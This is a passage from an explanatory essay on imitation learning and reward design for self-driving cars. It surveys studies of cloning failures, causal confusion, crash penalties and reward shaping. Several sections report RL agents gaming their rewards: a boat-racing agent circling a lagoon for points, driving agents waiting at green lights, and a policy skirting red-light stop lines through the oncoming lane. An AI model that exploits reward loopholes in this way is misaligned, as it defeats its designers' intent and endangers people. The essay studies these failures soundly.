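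Their insight is to count whole drives instead of single steps. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and one of a million candidate policies matches the expert exactly. A candidate that departs from the expert in more than one drive in a thousand has almost no chance of agreeing with 20,000 recorded drives from start to finish. The recordings will therefore almost certainly eliminate every such candidate, however long the drives are. The survivors go wrong in at most one drive in a thousand, at a cost of up to T each time, so the expected extra cost is at most T/1,000. (The numbers are invented.)

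The result assumes that the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as driving networks do, and that some setting of those parameters reproduces the expert. The second assumption is doubtful for human drivers, who notice things the sensors miss. People also vary from day to day. Foster and colleagues prove that a dependence on the square of the task length can return when experts are inconsistent, although it need not if mistakes are easy to recover from. In their experiments, on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitator worse, but the experts were trained policies rather than people.

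Steering causes another difficulty because a policy will almost never output exactly the expert's steering angle, so by a strict count it errs at every step. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that, in this case, if the learner does not know how the machine responds to its commands, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even in a stable machine, where disturbances die out by themselves. If every step enlarged the error by 1%, for example, an error of one centimetre would become about 1.4 metres after 500 steps and 210 metres after 1,000.

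The proof uses two machines that the learner cannot tell apart from the recordings, although a correction that stabilises one destabilises the other. The learner could leave the controls alone, which is safe for both machines, but then it would not be imitating the expert.

This too is a worst case, for smooth policies that always give the same output for the same input. In simulations, Simchowitz and colleagues reduced the error with diffusion policies, which can represent several possible actions at once, and reduced it further by having the policy commit to several actions in a row. For machines that can become unstable, they prove that no method using only recordings avoids exponential growth in error in every case. That proof assumes the learner doesn't know how the machine responds to its controls, but engineers usually know how their cars respond to steering. Even plain cloning avoids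 the problem if the recordings vary enough around the expert's usual path.

### What the recordings leave out

Careful drivers provide little of that variety. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) at Waymo tested how much this matters, using about 30 million examples of expert driving, or some 60 days at the wheel. Their network received a drawing of the scene from above, with other road users as boxes, and planned the next two seconds of the car's path. A separate controller turned the path into steering and acceleration.

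In simulation, the cloned policy stopped for signs and red lights and kept to its lane. It did much worse in situations that good drivers avoid. When the team placed the car off-centre before a bend, the policy failed to recover in any of the 20 variations. When it had to steer around a parked car, it hit the parked car about half the time and sometimes got stuck behind it.

The team then created examples of the mistakes missing from the demonstrations. They took recorded drives, shifted the car sideways or lengthwise by up to half a metre, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and drew a smooth path back to the original route. They let some of these altered drives run into other vehicles, and added training penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. They also switched off the imitation part of the training for a random half of the examples. The resulting policy, which also drove a real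 car, recovered in all 20 off-centre starts. It hit the parked car in 10% of the variations, some of which left too little time to steer around it.

Training from recordings clearly succeeded here, but it needed more than the recordings. They contained no real collisions, so engineers had to create some and penalise them during training. The plain clone also predicted the expert's path more accurately than the improved policy did, yet drove far worse, so a low prediction error is poor evidence that an agent is ready for the road.

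When demonstrations include no recoveries, a simpler remedy is to teach the agent to return to a state they do cover. *Abstraction-Guided Policy Recovery from Expert Demonstrations* (Ponnambalam, Oliehoek and Spaan, 2021) did this for small problems such as a taxi on a grid. If the taxi is in a position where no expert carried this passenger to this destination, the agent ignores the passenger and destination and looks for any recorded route from that position back to a demonstrated state. If it finds none, it asks a person for help. This suits a car that roadworks have forced off its route. It is less useful when the car is about to hit a pedestrian, because the nearest demonstrated state may lie beyond that person.

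### Copying the wrong cause

Recordings also show what the expert did but not why. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two policies trained on images from a camera inside the car. One policy's images include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings this light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the policy learns to brake when the light is on. On the road it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking has begun. The other policy's images leave out the dashboard, and it learns to brake for pedestrians.

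*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) expresses the mistake in probabilities:

P(brake | light is on) ≈ 1

P(brake | someone switches the light on) = P(brake), which is far below 1

Cloning learns the first probability, but safe driving depends on the second. The hazard is the common cause of the expert's braking and the light. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) notes that researchers also call this the latching problem, because the policy latches on to traces of earlier actions.

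Covering the dashboard does not remove all of these traces, because the car's own recent motion contains the same information. A car slowing for a stop sign will usually keep slowing, so a policy can predict the expert's actions well without detecting the sign. Bansal and colleagues addressed this by hiding the car's past positions in half of the training examples. De Haan and colleagues also cite an experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, where a policy given its own past path predicted the expert better than one without it. When driving, however, it averaged 6.5 collisions to the other policy's 3.4 and covered about half the distance, although the collision counts varied widely between runs.

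One remedy is to record more about the expert. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of the expert's gaze to guide the network towards the real causes of an action. This might help at the parked truck, where a good driver watches the gap in front of the bumper before anyone appears.

Trial and error is another remedy, which supports the argument for learning from experience. de Haan and colleagues trained a policy that could ignore any chosen part of its input, let different versions of it act, and looked for the version that earned the most reward. This search would quickly rule out a policy that brakes only for the dashboard light, but only after the policy had failed to brake, so the search should be run in a simulator.

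### Do more recordings help?

Carmakers can record far more driving than any research group, but more demonstrations do not always produce a better driving agent. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) compared policies trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of demonstrations in the driving simulator CARLA. The expert was a program with full knowledge of the scene. In most tests, the policy trained on 10 hours did best, particularly in dense traffic and in an unfamiliar town.

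One cause was what the team called the inertia problem. In recordings, a stationary car is nearly always still stationary a moment later, so the policy learned not to apply the throttle at low speed. It would stop and never start again, and the share of drives that failed this way rose with the amount of data. Having the network also predict the car's speed from the image reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The policy also reacted better to common vehicle models and colours than to rare ones. With 10 hours of data, it finished 97% of drives on the empty streets of its training town and 42% in dense traffic there. In dense traffic in a new town with new weather, it finished 24%.

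All 100 hours came from a town with 2.9 kilometres of road, so the later hours mostly repeated the earlier ones. The experiment shows that the number of hours is a poor measure of what a set of demonstrations can teach. Recordings from many cities are much more varied, and the experiment is not evidence that they eventually stop helping.

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, offer larger-scale evidence that the choice of recordings matters. They used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A separate model estimated how likely a driving program was to crash or nearly crash in each one. On the hardest 1% of test segments, a cloned policy trained on all the recordings hit something or left the road 9.7% of the time. That rate fell to 5.8% for a policy trained on only the hardest 10% of recordings, but rose to 7.7% for one trained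 on only the hardest 1%, so the policy also needed a good amount of ordinary driving.

### Adding a reward

The main purpose of the same Waymo project was to combine imitation with reinforcement learning. The training objective was the sum of two terms:

maximise E[return] + λ × E[log π(expert's action | s)]

The second term is behavioural cloning, weighted by λ. Both terms guide the policy in familiar situations, but the reward has most of the influence where recordings are scarce. The reward was only a penalty that began when the car came within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge. It could be this simple because the demonstrations supplied everything else about good driving.

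Lu and colleagues compared four policies, all trained on the hardest tenth of the recordings. Closed-loop imitation trains the policy in a simulator to make whole drives resemble the expert's.

| Policy | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, relative to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
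| Imitation with reinforcement learning | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the combined policy had 38% fewer failures than the best purely imitative policy. In one, a pedestrian got out of a double-parked car. The closed-loop imitator hit the pedestrian, while the combined policy left enough room. Over all segments, however, the combined policy had no advantage over closed-loop imitation, and it made less progress along the route. Some of its safety may have come from hesitation, although a small reward for progress recovered much of the distance and reduced safety only slightly.

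A failure in 2.8% of ten-second segments is about one every six minutes. This rate overstates the danger, because the other road users replayed their recorded movements and could not react. In 15 of 40 sampled failures on difficult segments, another vehicle ran into the car after the car had left its recorded path. Even so, the policy fails too often to be released to improve by itself on public roads.

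Newer systems are much stronger, and some, such as Xiaomi's DriveZero policy, perform well without imitating demonstrations. The first premise therefore does not depend on demonstrations, but a developer who leaves them out relies more on the reward function and the realism of the simulator.

### A person at the wheel during training

People can also guide an agent while it practises, which gives it demonstrations where it needs them. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, C-HAC, which was tested in the MetaDrive simulator on roads with traffic, cones and warning signs. The second of its two training stages is close to the process described in the argument for unaided learning.

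In the first stage, a person watches the simulated car and takes over with a steering wheel when it does something risky or foolish. The software gives the person's action a value of 1 and the action it replaced a value of −1. It also passes these values back to earlier situations, much as Q-learning does, so the agent learns which situations lead to a takeover. This stage uses no reward function.

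In the second stage the person leaves. A copy of the policy goes on learning from a reward function, while the original stays in reserve. At every step the software estimates the return that would follow each policy's action, with a margin of uncertainty, and lets the self-taught policy act only if

P(its action is better) > 1 − δ

Suppose the self-taught policy's action has an estimated return of 52 and the original policy's action has 50, each with a standard deviation of 2. The probability that the self-taught action is really better is about 76%. A δ of 0.1 requires 90% confidence, so the original policy keeps control.

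| Policy | Steps of human driving used | Collisions during training | Collisions per test drive | Successful test drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 50,000 | none | 0.12 | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning alone (DSAC) | none | about 7,400 | 0.47 | 77% |
| C-HAC, after human guidance | 15,000 | 36 | 0.31 | 83% |
| C-HAC, after both stages | 15,000 | 176 | 0.16 | 91% |

Cloning had the fewest collisions per drive because it covered very little distance. Its complete failure is surprising, since the cloned policies of Bansal and colleagues and Codevilla and colleagues could follow a road, and the comparison probably understates how well imitation works. The advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning is more convincing, because about an hour of supervised training produced a better driver than a million steps of trial and error, with a tiny fraction of the collisions.

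The last two rows are the most relevant to whether an agent can keep improving from a safe start. Without human help, the agent's success rate rose from 83% to 91% and its collisions per drive fell by about half, which is the kind of progress we would expect if the argument is right. But this took 950,000 further steps and another 140 collisions, even with a trusted policy ready to take control whenever confidence was low. Li, Wang and colleagues also prove that the combined policy's return can fall only so far below that of the human-guided policy, but this guarantee allows for collisions along the way. A starting policy that needs that many collisions to improve is acceptable in a simulator but not safe enough for a public road.

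### Demonstrations as evidence about the reward

An agent can also use demonstrations to work out what the expert cares about. If a driver gives up two seconds to pass a parked truck slowly, then the extra safety was worth at least two seconds to that driver. Every reward function that says otherwise is wrong, and the agent can discard it. In general it keeps the set

K = {r : V_r(expert) ≥ V_r(π) for every policy π}

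where V_r is the expected return under the reward function r. (People can also supply this kind of evidence by comparing pairs of drives.) The set K usually remains large. The driver's choice shows that safety beside the truck is worth at least two seconds, but it could be worth two thousand.

A cautious agent can deal with this by preparing for the worst reward function that remains, once the designer has fixed the scale of the rewards:

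choose π to maximise the smallest V_r(π) over all r in K

Such an agent behaves like the expert where the demonstrations are informative, and elsewhere it avoids anything that might be very bad. A delivery robot whose demonstrators never drove through a puddle would go around puddles, even though no one had told it that water was harmful.

This approach copes with gaps in the recordings better than cloning does, because it treats an unfamiliar situation as a possible danger instead of guessing what the expert would have done. But the designer still has to choose which features the reward function may contain. If none of them represents a blocked view, no demonstration can teach the agent that blocked views matter. Avoiding unfamiliar situations is also easier for a robot with a yard to move in than for a car in traffic, where other road users create many of those situations and stopping can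 be dangerous.

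## Why do reward functions for driving get safety wrong?

If no term in its reward function responds to a blocked view, an agent can pass parked trucks at 50 km/h for years without losing any reward. The second premise of the argument for unaided learning excludes this case by assuming that the reward function penalises unsafe acts. A designer can easily write down a penalty for crashing, which may make this premise look like the easiest of the five to satisfy, but the designer must also choose the penalty's size and assign a number to everything else that matters about a drive.

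### Why driving resists a formula

A program learning Go can use the result of the game as its reward because the rules determine who has won, but driving has no equivalent rules. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) lists what a complete reward function would have to cover: progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and the effects on everyone outside the car.

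Even progress is hard to score. The obvious measure is the share of the route covered. But suppose one taxi service always drops its passengers halfway, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both average 50% progress, but most people would much rather use the second. Breaking the law is even harder to score, because the penalties include fines, hours in court and sometimes prison, and there is no agreed way to convert between them. A driver who brakes late but safely can also frighten a passenger, which a formula that counts only collisions or real danger would miss.

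The designer then has to decide whose interests matter and how much. Passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, residents, carmakers and regulators want different things, and driving customs vary between regions. The right balance can also change between trips in the same car. A passenger on the way to a pharmacy may need urgent medicine or may just want a snack, and the car will not usually have that information.

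Knox and colleagues also found no research on how to measure whether one reward function for driving served people's interests better than another. Official statistics don't help much. California requires companies to report miles per disengagement, the average distance driven between times the automated system switches off or a safety driver takes control. That figure covers distance and one kind of unwanted event, but almost nothing else on the list.

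A reward function can combine safety and progress by pricing both in money. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of travel is worth $1 to a passenger (an invented figure), a death should weigh as much as 11.6 million kilometres of progress. The published reward functions gave safety far less weight than this.

### Crashing halfway or staying parked

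Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They examined ten reward functions in detail, and usually had to write to the researchers because only one of the ten papers fully described the problem its agent was solving. The nine reward functions they could test come from papers published between 2017 and 2020. The results therefore cover an early period of research and provide little evidence about the reward functions that companies use today.

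The simplest test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Nearly anyone would prefer the second, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the drive that crashed a higher return.

The reward function that Dosovitskiy and colleagues published with the CARLA simulator in 2017 barely penalised collisions. It gave 1 point for each metre of progress and a small bonus for gaining speed, and it subtracted 2 points if the car moved completely into the opposite lane. For total collision damage it subtracted 0.00002 points, equal to the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. Knox and colleagues calculated that the return on a one-kilometre trip was 1,003 for arriving, 501 for crashing halfway and 0 for staying parked.

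The test shows that the reward sets the wrong threshold for when a car should refuse to drive. This matters in thick fog or with a failing sensor, when the safest action may be to pull over and stay there. The test does not show that agents trained on this formula will learn to crash. They still have a reason to avoid crashes, since a crash ends the drive and forfeits the other 500 points.

### How many crashes are worth the trip?

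The other two reward functions ranked the crash last, so Knox and colleagues gave them a harder test, asking how likely a crash would have to be before staying parked scored as well as driving.

Take a 10 km trip with a reward of 1 per kilometre and a penalty of 20 for a crash. Arriving returns 10, staying parked returns 0, and crashing halfway returns 5 − 20 = −15. If p is the probability of arriving, driving and staying parked are equally good when

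0 = p × 10 + (1 − p) × (−15)

This gives p = 0.6, or three completed trips for every two crashes. Those five trips cover 3 × 10 + 2 × 5 = 40 km, so the break-even point is one crash every 20 km. A car that crashed every 25 km would earn more reward by driving than by staying at home.

With this formula the break-even distance in kilometres always equals the penalty, because each kilometre earns one point and each crash takes the penalty away. A designer who wants the car to stay parked unless it can drive a million kilometres per crash therefore needs a penalty of 1,000,000. (An agent has great difficulty learning from a penalty so large and so rare.)

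Isele and colleagues wrote one of the two surviving reward functions in 2018 for crossing junctions with a blocked view, a situation similar to the parked truck. It gave 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues estimated returns of 0.8 for a safe crossing, −10.1 for a crash halfway and −1 for waiting until time ran out. With these returns, crossing is better than waiting whenever the probability of crossing safely is above 0.835, or about five safe crossings per crash. Since a crossing is about 20 metres long, that is a crash every 110 metres.

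The other, by Cai and colleagues (2019), was the strictest of the nine, with a break-even point of about one crash per kilometre. Knox and colleagues roughly estimated how often drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash. Even under this formula, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as those teenagers and still score as well as a car that never moved.

These figures depend on assumptions about speeds, trip lengths and time limits. One of the nine reward functions was also for a racing video game, where crashing is harmless. Different assumptions would change the results, but hardly by a factor of thousands.

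A better objection is that designers keep the crash penalty low on purpose. An agent that has just begun to learn crashes constantly, so a realistic penalty will teach it not to drive, which is the best choice at its skill level, and it will never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy or gradually raising the penalty to its true value. Both fit the plan of training on demonstrations first, but a car that learns in service would need the full penalty from its first day on the road.

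The learning algorithm can shrink even a large penalty. Knox gives the example of clipping in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. Some algorithms limit every reward to a fixed range, such as −1 to 1, to keep training stable. With that range, a collision penalty of 1,000,000 counts only as much as a reward of 1 for arriving.

Discounting can have a similar effect. With ten steps a second and a discount factor of 0.9, a reward 2.2 seconds away is worth only a tenth of its full value. Liang and colleagues used these settings in one of the surveyed papers from 2018. A collision three seconds ahead would count for about 4% of its penalty, while the reward for going fast now counts in full. At 50 km/h the car covers 42 metres in three seconds, so it should start slowing for the truck at about this point. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward would have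 to be 23 seconds away to lose as much value as it does at 2.2 seconds with 0.9.

### Rewarding good habits

A twenty-minute drive has 12,000 steps at ten steps a second, and a reward that arrives only at the end gives the agent little information about which step was a mistake. Designers are therefore tempted to add rewards along the way for behaviour that usually goes with good driving. This is called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used it. Some rewarded the agent for overtaking or for keeping its distance from other vehicles. Others penalised it for leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes or turning the steering wheel.

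Each of these habits is sometimes dangerous. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, discourages the car from moving over for a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Rewards for other manoeuvres can also offset the penalty for a crash. Min and colleagues (2019) gave 0.5 points for overtaking a vehicle and took away 10 for a collision, so twenty overtakes make up for one crash.

A habit such as keeping to the lane centre is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the safety the designer wants. The proxy may work well for human drivers, since people who hold their lane steadily are probably safer than people who weave. But those drivers are not rewarded for staying in the centre, and they leave it when they have a reason to. An agent that maximises a centring reward has less reason to leave it, and may pass a truck half a metre closer than a good driver would. This is an example of Goodhart's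 law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Jaritz and colleagues saw a mild version in their racing agent, which took poor lines through bends because its reward favoured the middle of the track.

There is a safer way to give hints. The designer chooses a function Φ that scores how promising each state looks, and adds only the change in that score:

new reward = r + γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

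If γ is 1, these additions sum over a drive to Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. Moving towards the lane centre adds reward and moving away subtracts the same amount, so the agent gains nothing by repeating the manoeuvre. Under certain conditions, such as giving every final state the same Φ, the additions leave the best policy unchanged. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, eight used shaping, and none of the eight discussed such a guarantee.

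Reward shaping can create a loophole, a way to collect reward without doing the task. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes the classic example, the boat-racing game that Byrnes mentions. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored 20% more on average than human players.

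Roach, a driving agent from 2021, earned a reward at every step for matching a desired speed, which was zero at red lights. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) found in *CaRL* that agents trained with this reward sometimes learned to wait at green lights as well. Green phases in the CARLA simulator are short and red phases are long, so an agent that waited through the green could soon earn rewards for standing still again. In most training runs, the agents eventually stopped doing this, but the finished agents still approached green lights unusually slowly, presumably because they could collect the same rewards if the light turned red.

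Designers can also leave important things out of a reward function. An agent learns only from what affects its reward, so one rewarded only for progress has no incentive to brake or corner gently. Knox and colleagues judged that all ten of the reward functions they studied closely lacked at least one important attribute. They admit that this judgement is subjective, since nobody has a complete list of the attributes a reward function should include.

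### Tuning until the agent drives well

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions. All eight had used trial and error, the same loop of training and correction that Byrnes describes. This is probably why the survey found no catastrophic loopholes, since the teams would have noticed an obvious failure, such as a car driving in circles, and corrected it.

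Designing a reward function by trial and error works, but the result may work only under the conditions in which people watched it. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* with a task far simpler than driving. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It grows thirsty at random and cannot eat while thirsty, and its goal is to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

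The team first trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the results. When they changed the discount factor or the learning rate, the ranking changed almost completely. One reward function led to a total score between 5,000 and 20,000 with a discount factor of 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 with 0.8. For most pairs of learning algorithms, a reward function's rank under one was also of little or no use in predicting its rank under the other.

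Next they gave 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning an hour to build the best agent they could, using a reward function that had to work across different grid layouts. In the easy layouts, with food and water in neighbouring corners, 83% of the participants' final reward functions made the correct policy optimal, compared with 47% in the hardest layouts, with food and water in opposite corners. Of the 22 participants whose results allowed the comparison, 15 had tried a reward function that did much better than their final choice when the team trained other standard algorithms on it. One participant discarded a reward function that scored about 138,000 under a common algorithm and submitted one that scored about 1,000.

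The usual mistake was to rank the four situations by how good they seemed. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Because the agent maximises the sum of these rewards, it can stand at the water and drink forever, repeatedly collecting 0.3 without the risk of growing thirsty on the way to the food. Someone designing a reward function for driving could make the same mistake by adding a small bonus for every moment that the car drives slowly beside a parked truck. The agent's best plan might then be to pass the truck at walking pace, or to go round the block and pass it again.

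The participants had only an hour, and a professional team would find many such errors by watching its agents. But this check is a much weaker safeguard for a car that learns in service. The team would have watched agents trained for a fixed period, on certain roads and with certain settings, and the car would then go on optimising the same reward function for years in conditions nobody had tested. Knox and colleagues suspect that even ordinary researchers train their final agent for longer than the agents they used to choose the reward.

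### Testing the reward function itself

Later research has not removed these problems. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found that most driving rewards still added up separate terms for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Some gave safety no more weight than the rest. The simplest safety terms gave the same penalty for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. Others scaled the penalty with speed or began to penalise the car when a collision was only a few seconds away. None of the reviewed papers adapted the reward to the driving context, such as the weather. The only validation method the reviewers found was the set of manual checks by Knox and colleagues, which they considered impractical for a task as complex as driving.

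A more systematic check arrived in 2025. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares a reward function's ranking of drives with a person's. Let P be the number of pairs of drives that both put in the same order, and Q the number that they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, the coefficient is

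(P − Q) / (P + Q)

It runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement, and calculating it does not require training an agent.

Their driving example has returns of 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A gamble with a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked. Somebody who would rather stay parked reverses that pair but ranks the other five pairs as the formula does, which gives a coefficient of (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. This score is fairly good even though the formula ranks a 10% chance of crashing above staying parked.

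Changing the crash return to −100 would fix the disagreement and raise the coefficient to a perfect 1. But the new formula would still rank a drive with a 5% chance of crashing above staying parked, since 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. The coefficient can only detect errors in the comparisons it is given. For driving, these would have to include some very small risks, and people are bad at judging whether a one-in-a-million risk is worth taking to save ten minutes.

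The coefficient seems to help designers. In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. Six of them saw the coefficient, and agents trained on their reward functions landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the five who did not see it. The groups were tiny, and results varied widely within each. Those who saw the coefficient still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others, and more than a third of their agents' landings missed the pad, so the team trained a reward model directly on people's preferences. But learned rewards can fail too. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that a reward model can be accurate on its training data and still lead to a very poor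 policy.

### What a single reward cannot express

So far the trouble has been in choosing the numbers. For some goals, no choice of numbers will do.

Imagine a car driving through two stretches of an unmarked car park. It may keep left on both or keep right on both, because people on foot can then predict where it will go. Switching sides is dangerous. Let the reward depend on the current stretch and the current action, as it does in a standard decision process, and suppose that the state does not record which side the car used before. Keeping left throughout has to score higher than going left and then right, so on the second stretch

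r(left) > r(right)

But keeping right throughout also has to score higher than going right and then left, which requires

r(right) > r(left)

The two cannot both be true. The designer could solve the problem by adding the car's previous side to the state and penalising a switch, so this limit is often a reason to give the agent more memory. Designers can still easily run into it by accident, because they have to know which parts of the past will matter.

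In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks cannot be captured by any Markov reward, the standard kind. They found such tasks for each of three ways to define a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of whole histories. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed in 2023 that Markov rewards also cannot express most goals that combine several objectives or that depend on risk and not only on the average outcome. One such goal is "Arrive quickly, but never accept more than a one-in-a-million chance of a collision." A finite collision penalty still lets saved time make up for risk, as in the fast pass beside the truck.

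The argument for unaided learning doesn't depend on a perfect reward function, so these proofs weaken it less than they may seem to. A reward function can fail every test so far and still score the safer of two actions higher most of the time.

### Simple rewards and vast amounts of practice

Two projects from 2025 show how much a crude reward formula can achieve. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained entirely by self-play in Gigaflow, a simulator that could produce 42 years of driving experience per hour on a single eight-processor machine. The policy practised for 1.6 billion kilometres without any human data. It then beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks, including one built from recorded traffic, although each competitor had specialised in one benchmark. In simulation, it averaged 17.5 years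 of continuous driving between incidents.

Gigaflow's reward was fairly conventional. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes an attempt to build a similar system for the Estonian city of Tartu and lists the reward terms adopted from Gigaflow.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint on the route | 0.25 |
| Hitting a vehicle or the edge of the road at v metres per second | −C × (1 + 0.1v) |
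| Crossing the stop line at a red light | −C |
| Accelerating, braking or cornering too hard | up to −0.01 per step |
| Position and direction in the lane | small amounts at every step |
| Moving forward along the lane | up to 0.00025 per step |

Each simulated driver had its own randomly chosen weights, with C between 0 and 1, and the policy received those weights as an input. The traffic therefore included both careful and reckless drivers. For testing, Sisask and colleagues set every penalty to its maximum.

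Even at the maximum, the formula does badly on the break-even test. A collision at 50 km/h loses a car 2.4 points, about what it earns from ten waypoints. Waypoints are on average five seconds apart at the speed limit, so on a 50 km/h road, a car that crashed every 600 or 700 metres would score about as well as one that stayed parked. Yet according to Sisask and colleagues, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reported more than three million kilometres between incidents. The original weights may have differed somewhat, but a small difference could not explain so large a gap.

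The break-even test compares driving with staying parked, but an agent that can drive well rarely faces that choice. In most traffic it can both reach the next waypoint and avoid a collision, which earns more reward than doing only one. With enough practice it gets very good at both, even if the formula sets an absurd penalty for a crash. The penalty matters when safety and progress conflict, such as when slowing down for a truck adds two seconds and prevents one collision in 100,000 passes.

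CaRL, the second project, removes much of that conflict. Jaeger and colleagues built its reward around a single quantity, the percentage of the route completed:

rₜ = RCₜ × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T

RCₜ is the percentage of the route covered in the current step, which adds up to 100 over a full drive. Each p is a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the reward for a lesser fault, such as speeding. A collision ends the drive, and T then takes away 1 more point. (The DriveZero reward has a similar product.)

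This formula fails by the standards of Knox and colleagues because crashing halfway returns 50 − 1 = 49, while staying parked returns 0. But it doesn't reward speed, so slowing down beside a truck reduces the agent's return only slightly, through discounting, while a crash forfeits the reward for the rest of the route. The incentive to avoid crashing weakens towards the end of the drive, where a crash with 2% of the route left loses only 3 points. In another simulator, nuPlan, the drive continued for a fixed 15 seconds even after the car had finished its route, and Jaeger and colleagues had to add a survival bonus because the agent would otherwise have had no reward left to lose by crashing.

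The simple formula also benefited more from computing power. When the team quadrupled the amount of experience behind each update, agents trained with the older Roach reward hardly drove at all, and their average driving score fell from 34 out of 100 to 2. With the new reward, the score rose from 21 to 38. After 300 million training steps, CaRL reached 64, compared with 22 for Roach as originally published, and had about 85% fewer collisions with vehicles. A rule-based planner still did better, at 73, though it had advance information about the emergencies in the test. Jaeger and colleagues trained CaRL in the same simulated towns used to test it, and left the move to real cars for later.

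Sisask and colleagues had less success with their own system, which shows that the reward alone did not account for Gigaflow's results. Their two policies scored about 30 on a standard set of CARLA routes, while Gigaflow scored 93. The team had used much smaller networks and a different map. The better policy hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow's did, but the reward formula directly caused some of its other failures.

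One loophole involved stop signs. The team had deliberately left out a penalty for driving past them because their map did not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and the policy learned to stop only when it saw another vehicle coming. In 62% of 117 recorded violations, there was nobody it needed to wait for, but in 14% its failure to stop created a dangerous situation. Another loophole involved traffic lights, because the simulator drew the red stop line across only the lane entering the junction. In about 16% of the violations that the team inspected, the policy drove around the line through the oncoming lane. The Gigaflow policy hardly ever ran a red light, although its designers seem to have modelled the lights in a very similar way. It seems that a policy may or may not learn to exploit a loophole in its reward function, and designers will find out by watching how it drives.

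The tests also avoided several difficulties of real streets. The figure of 17.5 years comes from traffic made up of copies of the same policy, which are easier to coordinate with than people. *SPACeR* (2025), a later self-play project, names this as a main obstacle to using such policies on the road, because an agent that maximises reward may behave in ways that human drivers cannot predict. Agents of the Gigaflow type also receive exact positions from the simulator instead of camera images. According to *Pictura* (2026), on-board sensors can rarely supply this information. If those positions include a child standing behind a truck, the agent does not need to learn to be cautious when its view is blocked. Newer simulators, such as the one in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), have begun to train policies on simple drawn images of the scene instead.

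The reward function also needs accurate information. A simulator provides exact data on when two vehicles touch, how far a car is from the lane centre and what is around the corner. Toromanoff and colleagues relied on this in 2020, when they computed their agent's desired speed from data available only during training. A car that learned in service would have to calculate its reward from its own sensors. If the cameras missed a cyclist, the reward function would not penalise the car for passing too close, and the learning algorithm would update the policy as if the manoeuvre had succeeded.

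## Can an agent learn from harm that is rare or cannot be undone?

Even if a car's sensors miss nothing and its reward function fully accounts for the harm of a crash, its return goes down only after something bad happens. The third premise of the argument for unaided learning is that the car will make plenty of survivable mistakes, such as near misses and emergency stops, before any serious crash. The argument needs this premise because serious crashes are too rare to learn from, and a car may not be able to learn after one.

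### What a one-in-a-million crash does to an average

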